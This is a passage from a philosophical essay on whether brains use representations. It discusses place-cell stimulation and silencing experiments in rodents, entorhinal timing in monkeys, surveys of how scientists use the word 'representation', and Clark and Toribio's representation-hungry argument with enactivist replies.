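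Wentworth's theorem better supports the claim that an agent uses its model. The smell has gone by the time the rat chooses, so it can affect the choice only through what the rat has retained. That memory differs when the probabilities differ, and the rat's choice depends on it. However, the theorem applies to agents that always choose perfectly, and real rats make mistakes.

People conflate four claims under "no representations", and the proofs address the claim that behaviour needs no internal model. They show that sufficiently flexible agents must have the information a model would contain, though not necessarily any machinery that makes predictions from it. They don't address how much processing perception needs, or whether describing agents in terms of representations explains anything. They also don't show that anything in an agent has content, because the outsider's estimate of 0.70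 can be accurate even if no state of the robot is true or false.

The proofs do make it harder to explain behaviour by history alone. Hutto and Myin can say that a rat runs left because earlier runs to the left ended in cheese. But a robot that can achieve millions of different goals can't have practised them all, so its experience of the ramp must somehow affect how it pursues goals it has never had before. A radical enactivist can answer, as Myin did about the songbird, that experience changed the robot without storing information in it. Others would say that the robot now stores an estimate of the ramp's reliability. Experimenters could test for such an estimate by altering the robot's inner states one at a time. Altering a stored estimate should change the robot's choices wherever the ramp's reliability matters, whereas altering a single entry in a table would change only what it does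 about one goal in one situation.

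## Recording and stimulating the brains of navigating animals

Neuroscientists can now run a version of this test on mice. They find brain cells that are active when a mouse is in one place, switch those cells on when it is somewhere else, and see what it does. The cells are in the hippocampus, which mammals rely on for remembering events and for much of their navigation.

### Place cells

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat hippocampus that fired only or mostly when the rat was in one part of a platform and facing a certain way. O'Keefe's later recordings showed that many of these cells respond mainly to where the rat is. Each "place cell" has a place field, the patch of floor where it fires most. The psychologist Edward Tolman had proposed in 1948 that mammals find their way with a "cognitive map", and most neuroscientists now think that place cells are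 part of this map.

A single place cell only correlates with a location, which doesn't make it much of a map. Philosophers treat place cells as the standard example of a neural representation because of how the cells relate to one another. If cell A has its field by a door, cell B has its field next to A's, and cell C has its field at the far end of the room, A and B will often be active at about the same time, but A and C hardly ever will. Across hundreds of cells, the pattern of which ones fire together mirrors which places are close together. The cells don't have to be arranged in the brain like the places in the room.

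If rats find their way because of this resemblance, place cells form a structural representation, an internal state that guides behaviour because its structure resembles that of what it represents. Similarly, the distances on an underground map may be wrong, but it gets travellers to the right station because the stations are in the right order.

Recordings from place cells show that their activity carries information about where the animal is, and decoding its position from that activity shows that the information is in a usable format. To find out whether the animal uses this information, researchers have to stimulate or silence the cells.

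### Switching on chosen place cells

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run on a wheel with their heads held still while a 2-metre virtual track moved past them. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to stop in an unmarked stretch between 160 and 178.6 centimetres along the track, stay there for 3 seconds and lick at least three times. It failed if it licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the wall at the end. The mice succeeded on 61% of trials.

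The researchers had used viruses to give the hippocampal cells two extra proteins. One glows more brightly when a cell is active, and the other makes the cell fire when a laser hits it. In each session they first watched about 600 cells, roughly a quarter of which had place fields on the track. They then chose cells with fields in the reward zone and aimed the laser at them for about a second whenever the mouse passed the 105-centimetre mark. On average, only about 15 of these cells responded.

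The mice licked more around the 105-centimetre mark, where there was nothing to drink. The increase was larger when more of the targeted cells responded. Stimulating cells with fields near the start of the track did not have this effect, nor did stimulating a larger number of cells with no place field. The licking was therefore not just a result of general excitement in the hippocampus.

This is good evidence that the brain uses place-cell activity, but weaker evidence for a map, because reward-zone cells normally fire when a mouse is slowing down and licking. A radical enactivist can say that these cells are part of a licking habit and that the laser triggered it early. Robinson and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the stimulated cells might respond to reward rather than place, though they estimate only one or two such cells per session.

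The start-zone cells have fields between about 21 and 49 centimetres. When the laser activated them at 105 centimetres, the mice more often ran straight past the reward zone. Suppose the stimulation had completely reset a mouse's sense of place to 35 centimetres, the middle of the start zone. The reward zone would then seem to begin another 125 centimetres ahead, at 230 centimetres, which is beyond the end of the track. Robinson and colleagues suggest that in some mice, on some trials, the laser set back a running estimate of the distance covered, and that the sights along the track did not fully correct it.

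This is harder to explain as a triggered habit, because the mice overshot after the laser had been switched off, and the stimulation had not significantly changed their speed. But start-zone cells normally fire during fast, steady running, so the laser may have prolonged that running in some less obvious way. The effect was also inconsistent. Overshoots increased in six of the nine sessions, and on some trials the mice stopped in the right place but failed to lick in time.

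Stimulating place cells with the laser also suppressed some other place cells. Stimulating cells without place fields did not, even though more of them responded to the laser. This suppression may explain how stimulating so few cells could change what a mouse did. By the end of a session, many place fields had also shifted towards the middle of the track. Place cells evidently influence one another, as the parts of a map would have to for a change in one part to update the rest.

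### Silencing the hippocampus before a choice

Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, asked when rats need this activity. Their rats looked for food in a square arena, 1.6 metres on each side, with six wells of sand. Only one well, a different one each day, had food within reach. Every well also contained food the rats couldn't reach, so they couldn't find the right one by smell. The rats found it in the first set of trials and had to return to it 90 minutes later.

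The researchers trained two groups of rats in different ways. In map-like training, a rat started from different sides of the arena during the day, so it had to learn where the well was in the room. In body-centred training, it started from the same side all day and could repeat the same run, such as going ahead and then right. After about twelve sessions, both groups were good at the task.

When the researchers drew curtains around the arena and removed the landmarks inside it, the map-trained rats fell to chance, but the body-centred rats did as well as before. The body-centred rats also still found the food when the researchers moved both it and the starting point to the opposite side. The map-trained rats could find the well from a side they had not started from that day.

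Miniature microscopes on the rats' heads recorded hippocampal activity during the 10 seconds before they left the start box. Some of the active cells had fields at the wells, as much as 1.5 metres away. In map-trained rats, most of these cells had a field at just one well, while in body-centred rats they often had fields at two or more. Cells for the correct well made up a larger share of the activity before correct choices than before wrong ones. Before wrong choices, cells for the well the rat was about to visit were still active more often than chance.

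Gobbo and colleagues also decoded this activity. They worked out rules for predicting a rat's position from its cells while it explored the arena, then applied them to the activity in the start box. The decoded locations were at the wells more often than chance, and they were closer to the correct well in map-trained rats than in body-centred ones.

For the silencing experiment, the researchers gave new rats a protein that stops cells firing when red light reaches them. Optical fibres carried the light to the upper part of the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Control rats also had the fibres and the light, but their protein does not silence cells. The light was on only while the rat was in the start box.

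| Training | Protein | Rats | Effect of the light on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map-like | silencing | 9 | clearly worse |
| Map-like | control | 5 | no significant change |
| Body-centred | silencing | 8 | no significant change |
| Body-centred | control | 6 | no significant change |

Using light to silence the hippocampus for the whole trial did not make the map-trained rats perform significantly worse than silencing it only while they were in the start box. So the hippocampus seems to have made most of its contribution to their choice before they set off.

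The body-centred rats managed without this activity, which fits what radical enactivists say about familiar routes. But they still had to remember that day's run for an hour and a half, so something in them had to keep a trace of it. Gobbo and colleagues suggest that another brain area, the striatum, may keep this trace.

The experiment shows that rats using a map-like strategy need hippocampal activity before they leave. It doesn't show that the cells for a particular well direct the rat to that well, because the light also silenced many other cells and reduced the bursts of hippocampal activity known as sharp-wave ripples. The map-like task is arguably harder too, so any disturbance might impair performance on it more. And the map-trained rats still did better than chance, perhaps because some cells escaped the light or because the rats got their bearings once they were in the arena. To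 show that the cells for a particular well direct the rat there, someone would have to silence or stimulate those cells alone.

### Monkeys moving between landmarks they cannot see

A rat in an arena can check its position against what it sees. Neupane, Fiete and Jazayeri (2024), in *Mental navigation in the primate entorhinal cortex*, tested monkeys without this visual feedback. They taught two monkeys the fixed order of six pictures in a row. Pushing a joystick moved the row past a central point at a constant speed, one picture every 0.65 seconds. The monkeys first practised with the pictures visible. In the main task, they saw only the starting picture and the target, and the screen above the central point went blank as soon as they pushed the joystick. If the target was three pictures to the right, they had to push right for 1.95 seconds.

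Six starting pictures with five possible targets each make 30 pairs. The monkeys trained on 15 of them and did well on the other 15 from the first session. A separate habit for each pair cannot explain this, because the monkeys had not practised the new pairs. They must have learned something about the order and spacing of the row as a whole.

The researchers recorded from the entorhinal cortex, which is closely connected to the hippocampus. In over a third of the cells, activity rose and fell about every 0.65 seconds while the screen was blank, as if the hidden pictures were going by. The monkeys' eye and hand movements had no such rhythm. The cells' rhythm was weaker on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, and slightly slower on trials where they pushed for too long.

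The rhythm may also have made the monkeys more accurate. When people or animals time an interval without any markers, their errors usually grow in proportion to its length. A typical error of 10%, for example, would be 0.065 seconds for one gap and 0.195 seconds for three gaps timed as a single interval. If a monkey instead timed each gap afresh, with independent errors, the typical error for three gaps would be only √3 × 0.065, or about 0.11 seconds. The monkeys' errors did grow more slowly than in proportion to the interval's length, and a model that started afresh at each hidden picture fitted their behaviour better than one that didn't.

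So the cells fired in time with pictures that were not there, and their timing correlated with the monkeys' successes and mistakes. But Neupane and colleagues did not stimulate or silence the cells, so we can't be sure that the rhythm guided how the monkeys moved the joystick. They explain the rhythm with a network that settles into stable patterns of activity, using the kind of mathematics that Beer and Chemero recommend. An enactivist could accept the whole model and say that practice with the visible pictures had tuned the monkeys' brains to their rhythm. But the monkeys would still have an inner process whose timing matches the absent row, and it is hard to see how they could do the task without one.

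### Whether anyone has observed a representation

Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue in *Neural Representations Observed* that the debate about whether to posit representations is out of date, because neuroscientists now observe and manipulate them just as they do nerve cells. They say a sensory signal counts as a representation only if it carries information about something outside the system, similar signals go with similar outside states, and the system uses the signals to guide behaviour. One of their main examples is the motion area MT. They don't discuss the representation of space, but place cells seem to pass their test too, now that Robinson and colleagues have provided evidence that the signals guide behaviour.

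Drayson, in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, disagrees with Thomson and Piccinini, and treats their arguments from observation and from manipulation separately. This is sensible, because recordings alone don't show whether the animal uses what the experimenter sees. Thomson and Piccinini's definition also makes misrepresentation depend on a signal's function, a view they share with Dretske and Millikan. Scientists can observe the firing with a microscope and use a laser to test its effects, but they have to infer the function.

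Facchin (2023), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that nobody has observed even the vehicles of structural representations. By the standard definition, such a vehicle must resemble its target in structure, and the resemblance must guide action. The vehicle must also be able to guide action when the target isn't affecting it, and the system must be able to detect the vehicle's errors. For the structures to resemble each other, each relevant part of the vehicle must match one part of the target. Facchin says that brain cells routinely fail to meet this requirement. Place cells respond to smells, touch and the timing of events as well as location, so they are like a dot on a map that stands for both Paris and Rome.

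A group of cells can identify a single location even when each cell fires in several places. If cell A fires by the door and in the middle of a room, and cell B fires in the middle and by the window, neither cell alone picks out one place. Together they distinguish all three, because only A fires by the door, both fire in the middle, and only B fires by the window. Decoding an animal's location from the activity of many cells works for the same reason.

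Facchin could answer that the resemblance has to hold within a single vehicle, not across a series of states. The state in which A and B fire together corresponds to one place, so it is more like a pin in a map than a map. This is a better objection, but some hippocampal activity has the required structure. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported that just before a rat set off for a remembered spot, its place cells fired in rapid sequences that traced the path it was about to take. Each sequence is a single event, and the order of its parts matches the order of places along the path.

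Facchin mostly sets aside neural activity not triggered by an outside stimulus, on the grounds that we have no way of connecting it to a target. Gobbo and colleagues fitted a decoder while rats explored and then applied it in the start box, which is a reasonable way to make that connection. Their microscopes were too slow to show whether the start-box activity came in sequences, but they cite recent experiments with a different maze in which animals needed such sequences to navigate flexibly, though not for a simpler task.

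Both sides cite an experiment in which Konstantin Hartmann and colleagues gave rats infrared sensors wired to the part of the brain that processes touch. Facchin emphasises that the rats eventually learned to use the sensors even when the wiring did not follow the brain's map of the body. Thomson and Piccinini emphasise that the rats became disoriented when the wiring was scrambled after they had learned it. Both findings make sense if the rats rely on which signals go with which directions, and not on where in the brain the signals arrive. That weakens the case for maps made of neighbouring patches of brain, but not the case for place cells, whose map-like structure lies in their activity.

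### Similarity without content

In *Similarity-Based Cognition*, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept that the activity of place cells resembles the layout of the surroundings, and that this resemblance may help explain how rats navigate. But they deny that the resemblance amounts to content, for much the same reason that tree rings have no content. They conclude that defenders of structural representations still have to solve the hard problem of content.

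They also deny that rats use place cells as a map. They found no evidence that another part of the brain evaluates the routes and chooses between them, which would be necessary for the sequences before a journey to count as planning. They suggest that the sequences are an early stage of the action itself, just as drawing back an arm is part of throwing a ball.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto wrote this before the stimulation and silencing experiments, which make it harder to deny that rodents use place cells to guide their behaviour. The start-box activity could still be an early stage of the run, although that doesn't fit well with the activity of many cells for wells the rat did not go on to visit. Nobody has yet found the process that evaluates the options. The experiments don't affect Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's argument about content, because it never depended on place cells having no role in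 behaviour.

### What a wrong map would have to do

To show that an animal has a map that can be wrong, researchers would first have to establish which brain activity goes with which place while the animal is behaving normally. The activity for place A would then have to occur while the animal was in place B, and the animal would have to do what would be right in A. Changing the activity should change the behaviour to match. The behaviour should also be more than a response already tied to the active cells, as licking is tied to the reward zone.

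Errors that arise naturally meet some of these conditions. *Grid cells* in the entorhinal cortex fire at regularly spaced points across the floor. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025) describes mice that searched for a lever in the dark and then ran home. The orientation of a mouse's grid drifted during the search, and the drift correlated with the direction in which the mouse then headed home. *Hippocampal firing fields anchored to a moving object predict homing direction* (2023) reports a similar result in the hippocampus. About a quarter of the principal cells there had firing fields around the lever, and in 24% of those cells, activity on a single trial predicted which way the mouse would run.

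In these experiments, animals tend to miss home when their cells' activity is out of line with the room. But the researchers did not cause the drift in the cells' activity, so a faulty sense of direction elsewhere in the brain could have caused both the drift and the missed runs. Robinson and colleagues did cause the misplaced activity in the overshooting mice, but running too far is such a simple mistake that a disturbed habit might explain it.

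A better test would combine the two. Suppose a mouse knows a maze well, and food appears in a new spot that it has so far reached from only one side. The experimenter puts the mouse down somewhere else and activates the cells for the west arm. If the mouse then makes the turns that would lead from the west arm to the food, a route it has never taken, no stored habit would explain them. No experiment has yet shown this.

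A radical enactivist could still say that the mouse's behaviour only failed to fit its surroundings, and that nothing in the mouse was false. But to predict its turns, the enactivist would have to work out the route from the west arm, even though the mouse was somewhere else. That is very close to what representationalists mean when they say that the mouse's brain wrongly represented it as being in the west arm.

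## Surveys of what scientists mean by representation

A 2023 survey suggests that many neuroscientists would hesitate to say that a mouse's brain wrongly represented the mouse as being in the west arm. Representationalists often appeal to what neuroscientists say and do. Thomson and Piccinini, for example, argue that neuroscientists now observe representations. But if neuroscientists can't say when brain activity represents something and when it only responds to it, their use of the word is weak evidence that brains contain representations. Calling brain activity a representation may also explain less than representationalists assume.

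### Rating descriptions of invented experiments

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), Luis Favela and the philosopher Edouard Machery surveyed people by describing invented brain studies and asking which words fitted the results, rather than asking them to define representation.

In one of the survey's scenarios, volunteers look at alternating pictures of faces and houses while an electrode records from single cells in the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Participants saw sample pictures and a graph of the activity, then rated six descriptions of it from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three imply that the activity stands for something: it "represents" the faces, is "about" them or "identifies" them. Two describe only cause and effect: it "responds to" the faces or "processes"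 them. The sixth is that the activity "carries information" about the faces.

Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised the survey online. After excluding some of the 736 people who completed it, such as those who couldn't say what it had been about, they analysed responses from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Even if all 736 had come through the emails, that would be only about one for every twenty sent, so the participants may not be typical of their fields.

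When asked directly, an overwhelming majority in each discipline said that cognition involves representations. But the neuroscientists and psychologists were much less sure when they rated the scenarios. They tended to agree that the activity responded to the faces, processed them and carried information about them, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented them. Their ratings of this last claim clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two opposed camps.

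Each participant rated four scenarios. In three of them, Favela and Machery varied one feature to see whether it made participants more willing to say "represents".

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| The activity comes from a single cell, or from a whole brain area | No significant effect |
| The area responds only to faces, or to faces and houses | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; neuroscientists showed no significant difference |
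| The activity merely correlates with faces, or the area also belongs to a wider network | No significant effect |
| An area that responds to faces responds once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation |

Participants from the three disciplines gave very similar answers. In the first three scenarios, the choice of description accounted for about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and the participant's discipline accounted for 0.3% or less. Philosophers were somewhat less reluctant than the others to say that the brain had made a mistake about the house. Two of the predictions that Favela and Machery had registered in advance were wrong. They had expected scientists to treat all six descriptions alike and to accept that the response to the house was a misrepresentation.

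Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation seems imprecise, because researchers don't seem to know what brain activity must be like to count as a representation. Researchers also don't seem to distinguish representations, which can be wrong, from natural signs such as smoke, which cannot. Favela and Machery recommended either reforming the concept or eliminating it.

The results give Hutto and Myin some support, since the descriptions that scientists accepted most readily would also fit tree rings. But the same scientists overwhelmingly said that cognition involves representations, so the survey is not evidence that they have given up the idea. Inman Harvey, a long-standing critic of the concept, suggested that even this agreement may be superficial, because one person may answer yes thinking that representations explain cognition, and another thinking that a theory of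 cognition has to explain them.

### Other reasons for choosing the middle of the scale

Researchers with a clear concept of representation could still answer "neither agree nor disagree" if a scenario gave them too little information, just as a doctor with a clear idea of pneumonia couldn't tell from a cough alone whether a patient had it. By Baker and colleagues' standards, a correlation between brain activity and faces doesn't show that the brain uses that activity. Someone who thinks representation requires use should therefore be undecided about most of these scenarios.

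The network scenario was supposed to supply the missing fact, but it made no difference to ratings of "represents". That counts against this explanation, though not decisively, since the area's being part of a network doesn't prove that the rest of the network uses its activity. A scenario in which researchers silenced the area and volunteers stopped recognising faces would have been a better test.

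Ben Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, points out that the scenario described the area's function as what it does in a larger system, not what natural selection favoured it for doing. Millikan's account of content depends on the second kind of function, so the survey didn't test whether scientists share her view. Baker suggests comparing a small process found in one species with a large and evolutionarily old one. Favela and Machery, in *Reply to Ben Baker*, doubt that mentioning evolution would have changed the answers, but agree that only an experiment could settle the question.

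Another possible explanation for the reluctance to speak of misrepresentation is that scientists may want to know a good deal about what a brain area does before saying it has misrepresented something. A reader raised this possibility in the comments on Favela and Machery (2024), in *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*. The reply conceded that the data cannot exclude it, but noted that scientists know the face area well and that responding to a house doesn't seem to be its function.

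The neuroscientists' answers differed in the same direction as the psychologists' depending on whether the area responded only to faces. If this made no difference to neuroscientists in general, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 6% of the time. Favela and Machery had set a strict threshold of 0.5%, so they were right not to count the gap as an effect, but the result doesn't show that neuroscientists are indifferent to whether an area responds only to faces.

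Scientists are also much less cautious in print, where talk of "face representations" is common. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), a podcast discussion of the survey, the neuroscientist John Krakauer argued that researchers draw distinctions only when asked to. He said they rarely describe a spinal cord signal that correlates with a muscle's position as representing that position, but do talk of representation when they find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions. Machery replied that an analysis of published papers could test this.

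### Using a concept without sorting things by it

In a commentary, Richmond (2023) accepts the survey's results but rejects its conclusion. On Richmond's reading, Favela and Machery assume that the concept of representation can help science only by sorting brain activity into representations and everything else. But scientific concepts can be useful in other ways. Researchers who study misinformation borrow models of how viruses spread, and engineers use fluid mechanics to model traffic without believing that traffic is a fluid. Asking those engineers to rate the statement "the traffic is a fluid" would reveal nothing about why the models work. Richmond adds that participants may have been wary because the questions came from philosophers, who are known to be particular about the word "representation".

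*Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) develops the objection and suggests testing what a concept helps scientists do. Its model is a study by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who described a simple system to one group of people by what its parts were for, and to another by how they worked. The two groups then reasoned differently about what caused what. In a similar test, neuroscientists could look at identical recordings, with half of them reading that the cells "represent" faces and half that they "respond to" faces. If the "represent" group made better predictions or designed better experiments, the word would be helping them. If they didn't, that would be much stronger evidence against the word than middling ratings are.

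Richmond's point is a good defence of the word "representation", but it gives little support to the claim that brains literally contain representations. Models that treat traffic as a liquid work well, but that is no reason to believe that there is liquid on the roads. If "representation" helps neuroscientists in the same way, its usefulness fits Egan's view that content is a gloss at least as well as it fits Shea's realism. Someone who claims that place cells really represent places, and that tree rings don't represent anything, needs the concept to distinguish things that represent from things that don't.

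Another defence is that researchers' aims determine how they use the word. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, give the example of retinal cells, which respond to pressure as well as light, which is why people see flashes when they press on their eyes. Scientists say the cells represent light, not pressure, because they want to explain vision. Egan made the related point in Middlebrooks's discussion that saying a state in a frog's brain "represents a fly" picks out the cause that matters for explaining how frogs catch prey.

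The sample scenario that Favela and Machery published mentions the pictures, the electrode and the brain area, but not what the researchers were trying to explain. Participants may therefore have lacked information they would normally rely on. Still, it wasn't hard to guess that a study of the face area was about recognising faces, and the network scenario was designed to make that clearer.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think the ambiguity is unavoidable for now, because nobody yet knows what a successful explanation of memory or perception will look like. That is a reasonable excuse for using "representation" loosely, but it also means that representationalists cannot yet cite neuroscience as a finished example of explanation by representations.

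### Asking for definitions

An earlier survey instead asked scientists what they meant by representation. For *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (2017), Vilarroya emailed 266 researchers who had published papers between 2010 and 2015. About half studied place cells. The others used multivoxel pattern analysis to try to work out from patterns in brain scans what a person was seeing or thinking about. Vilarroya asked them how they intuitively defined representation, whether and how it could be measured, and whether to look for it in cells, groups of cells or networks. He received 102 answers.

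All but one of those who answered thought that representation involves something in the brain and something in the environment. Vilarroya believes that most would accept a minimal definition, on which a pattern of neural activity represents a feature of the environment if it stands for that feature in the brain's workings. Some respondents said that the activity points to the feature or carries information about it, and others that it encodes or mirrors it.

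Vilarroya drew seven conditions for a genuine neural representation from these answers and the published research. The neural activity must be built up systematically from its parts. It must be able to perform its function when the thing it represents is absent, and scientists need good grounds for thinking that their measurements reflect the activity. The thing represented must be measurable. It must also exist independently of the activity, so that an observer can tell when an animal has mistaken a fox for a rabbit. It must matter to the animal, because a search through enough data might turn up cells that respond only to an irrelevant property, such as weighing less than 125 grams. The activity must also correlate reliably with the thing represented.

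Vilarroya found that pattern analysis met some of these conditions better than others. Brain scanners measure oxygen in the blood, which is only an indirect sign of nerve cell activity, so he thought it was still unclear whether the patterns reflect the right neural activity. To test whether activity can play its role when the thing it represents is absent, he suggested triggering it artificially and checking that it has its usual effects. Robinson and colleagues later ran a similar test with place cells.

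These conditions require much more than correlation, and they allow for error, which Favela and Machery's participants were reluctant to attribute to the brain. The difference is probably due largely to method. Vilarroya doesn't report how many scientists supported each condition, and he took some of the content from his own reading of the literature. He also selected only papers that used "representation" in the sense of standing for something, so it isn't surprising that their authors defined it that way. Favela and Machery avoided these problems by observing how people applied the word, but they tested only a narrow range of cases, all involving pictures in front of the viewer.

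The surveys found that scientists will look for representations at any scale, from one cell to the whole brain. Vilarroya regards this as pragmatic, while Favela and Machery see it as a sign of imprecision. Vilarroya's reading is more convincing here, because people can understand what something is without specifying how big it must be. A map, for example, can be a few centimetres wide or cover a wall.

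### Reform, elimination or tolerance

Favela and Machery have softened their conclusion. In a preprint of the survey, they called the current situation "untenable" (Favela and Machery 2022). By 2024 they had added the option of leaving the concept as it is, since imprecise terms can help researchers in different fields talk to each other. They compared it with "gene", which biologists have used productively for a century without agreeing on exactly what it means. In the 2025 discussion, however, Favela still preferred to drop the word "representation". Machery had come to doubt that reform would work, because scientists tend to ignore or alter the definitions philosophers offer them.

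Others disagree about what to do. Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go?*, objects to encouraging imprecision about an important concept. He would reserve the word "representation" for what people do when they consciously think and plan, an ability that Alzheimer's disease can destroy, and would not apply it to cells that merely carry information. Rosa Cao, a philosopher trained in neuroscience, would let neuroscientists keep using the word in their own way as long as nobody mistakes that use for an explanation of thought. *Representation crisis* (2024), a commentary sympathetic to enactivism, welcomes the survey and holds that people develop mental representations through culture, which is close to Hutto and Myin's position. Work on reform also continues, for example in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024),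 which appeared in a leading neuroscience journal in 2026.

Favela hopes to run a larger survey that could compare branches of neuroscience, which the first had too few participants to do. Better data would show more precisely where researchers use the word "representation" differently, and whether philosophers who cite neuroscientists on representations are talking about the same thing, but would not show whether brains have representations. Eighteenth-century chemists were confident that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist, and biologists still disagree about how to define a gene even though genes are real. Similarly, activating a few place cells changes where a mouse licks, whatever neuroscientists call the activity.

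## Arguments about thought of absent, possible and abstract things

A mouse on a track can see the track, and a fielder can usually see the ball. But people also plan holidays months ahead, wonder how life would have gone in another job, and talk about everything the Pope owns. Many philosophers who are willing to explain catching a ball without representations doubt that anyone can explain this kind of thinking that way.

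### The argument from representation-hungry tasks

Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, gave the argument its standard form. They were answering people who had drawn general conclusions from simple robots and the Watt governor. They agreed that a robot can avoid a wall without representing it, because the wall is there to be sensed. Their argument concerns tasks where nothing suitable is there to be sensed:

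1. People and some animals deal successfully with things that are absent, merely possible, or physically too varied for any one signal to pick them out.
2. In these cases, current stimulation is not enough to guide what they do.
3. Something must guide it, and the obvious candidate is an inner state that stands in for the missing thing.
4. So nobody is entitled to say that all cognition does without representations until they have explained these cases in some other way.

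The Pope's belongings are an example of a physically varied group. His ring, robes and staff look nothing alike, so no pattern in the light corresponds to papal property. Clark and Toribio argue that to think about such things as a group, a person must first classify many different inputs under one heading. The person then uses the inner state corresponding to that heading in further thinking.

They also give an example from macaques. A macaque that grooms a high-ranking female can expect her support in a fight. Others that have seen the grooming avoid fighting the groomer, even long after the grooming has stopped. This seems to require a memory of what they saw and some inner record of who ranks where.

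In the 2026 preprint *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin, an opponent of representations, stresses that the representation-hungry challenge is a challenge, not a proof. Clark and Toribio acknowledge that an unexpected explanation without representations might turn up. An opponent can therefore answer them by producing one, by showing that the surroundings supply more guidance than Clark and Toribio think, or by giving up the claim to explain all of cognition.

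### Limiting the claim to perception and action

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that skilled activities such as driving don't need representations but deliberate planning does. This fits much of the evidence on how people judge steps and doorways and catch ordinary fly balls. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, call this kind of solution "quick and dirty" because its defenders must draw a sharp line between lower and higher cognition and then justify it.

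Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, argues that the position contradicts itself. Its defenders say that explanations of skilled activity don't need representations, but also that plans are representations. Plans often start, guide and limit skilled activity, so a full explanation of the activity has to mention them. Dreyfus suggested that a plan merely triggers the skill, which then runs by itself. That is hard to believe of someone who takes every corner slowly because they plan to deliver a cake to a wedding.

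The contradiction disappears if the claim is only that the skill itself contains no representations. When someone turns up the heating because guests are coming, their belief about the guests helps explain why the room gets warm, but nothing in the thermostat represents guests. Dreyfus could similarly say that a driver's plan alters the skill from outside. He would still need to explain how the plan does this at every corner. Representationalists have a similar problem, since Schlosser acknowledges that it is unclear how an intention such as "drive gently" connects with detailed commands to the muscles. The limited claim is therefore consistent, but it concedes that representationalists may be right about planning and abstract thought.

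### Absence without a stand-in

In *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014), Degenaar and Myin deny that a thing's absence gives us any special reason to posit an internal representation of it. They imagine a woman who has walked around a sideboard in her hallway for years. Someone takes the sideboard away, and in the dark she walks the same curve as before. If she was not representing the sideboard while it was there, removing it can hardly have made her start representing it. Her past dealings with the sideboard still shape how she walks.

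This is right about the sideboard, but the woman's curve no longer serves any purpose, and Clark and Toribio were interested in behaviour that suits an absent thing. Suppose instead that her flatmate phones to say the sideboard is now against the opposite wall. She comes home in the dark and curves the other way, though she has never walked around a sideboard in that position. An enactivist can say that the call changed how she was ready to walk. But the call also changed where she will feel for the keys in the sideboard's top drawer, and what she will tell a visitor who is about to bump into it. One sentence altered all these actions to fit a single fact about the room, and the obvious explanation is that she has retained that fact.

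Degenaar and Myin expect the objection that the sideboard is a special case, so they turn to mental imagery, where the thing imagined is normally absent. Many of the brain areas involved in seeing are also active in imagining. People who picture an object tend to repeat some of the eye movements they would make when looking at it, and random eye movements disrupt the mental image. Imagining may therefore be a partial re-enactment of seeing, in which case it need not involve representations unless seeing does.

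Imagination is difficult for enactivists to explain because, on their account, seeing depends on both the perceiver and the object. When I turn a mug, the handle comes into view because the mug has a handle. When I only imagine turning it, nothing in front of me changes, yet I "see" the handle appear at about the right moment. Something in me has to supply what the mug would have supplied. It could be a chain of associations, like the one that lets me continue a familiar tune in my head, but that is less plausible for an object I know only from a description.

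Degenaar and Myin treat the case of physically varied things in much the same way. A person can move a small piece of iron by pushing it, blowing on it or holding a magnet near it. These causes have little in common but produce the same effect, and the iron's movement does not represent them. So an inner state is not a representation just because many different inputs lead to it.

Facchin adds the example of an artificial neural network that learned to tell the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks. No single feature of the echo distinguishes the two. The network still did well with no layer between input and output, so it did not need the intermediate patterns of activity that most philosophers would count as its representations.

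These are good objections to the idea that variety alone requires representation. But the Pope's belongings differ from mines in a more important way, because a thing can stop being the Pope's without changing physically. If the Pope sells the ring this afternoon, no network could detect the sale in the light from the ring, however long it trained. A person who hears about the sale stops counting the ring among the Pope's things, and knows to ask someone else about borrowing it. The iron does nothing comparable. Degenaar and Myin allow that a state's wider role in thinking might make it a representation, and say only that this would be a different argument, though it seems to be a better one.

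### Information left in the surroundings

Facchin disputes the claim that current stimulation is not enough. He describes Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport and wants to see Milan Cathedral, about 60 kilometres away. She can't see the cathedral from the airport, and she has no map of Milan in her head because she has never been there. She reaches the cathedral by following signs, reading the metro map, checking her phone or asking someone. Expert bartenders line up glasses in the order people asked for their drinks, so that they don't have to remember it. Some wasps leave a chemical mark where they have already been.

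He concludes that the argument depends on the false assumption that information about an absent thing is generally absent too. The examples do show that people and animals often keep information outside their heads, and that a theorist who studies brains in isolation could easily overestimate how much a brain has to store.

But the signs at Malpensa give equally good directions to the cathedral and the car park, and nothing at the airport tells Benedetta that she is going to the cathedral. Facchin anticipates this kind of question and replies that he is only removing an argument for representations, not explaining Benedetta's choices. He hasn't quite removed it, because his opponents don't need surroundings to be uninformative in general. A few kinds of case where the surroundings don't settle what a person does are enough to challenge the claim that no cognition involves representations,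 and pursuing a goal looks like one of them.

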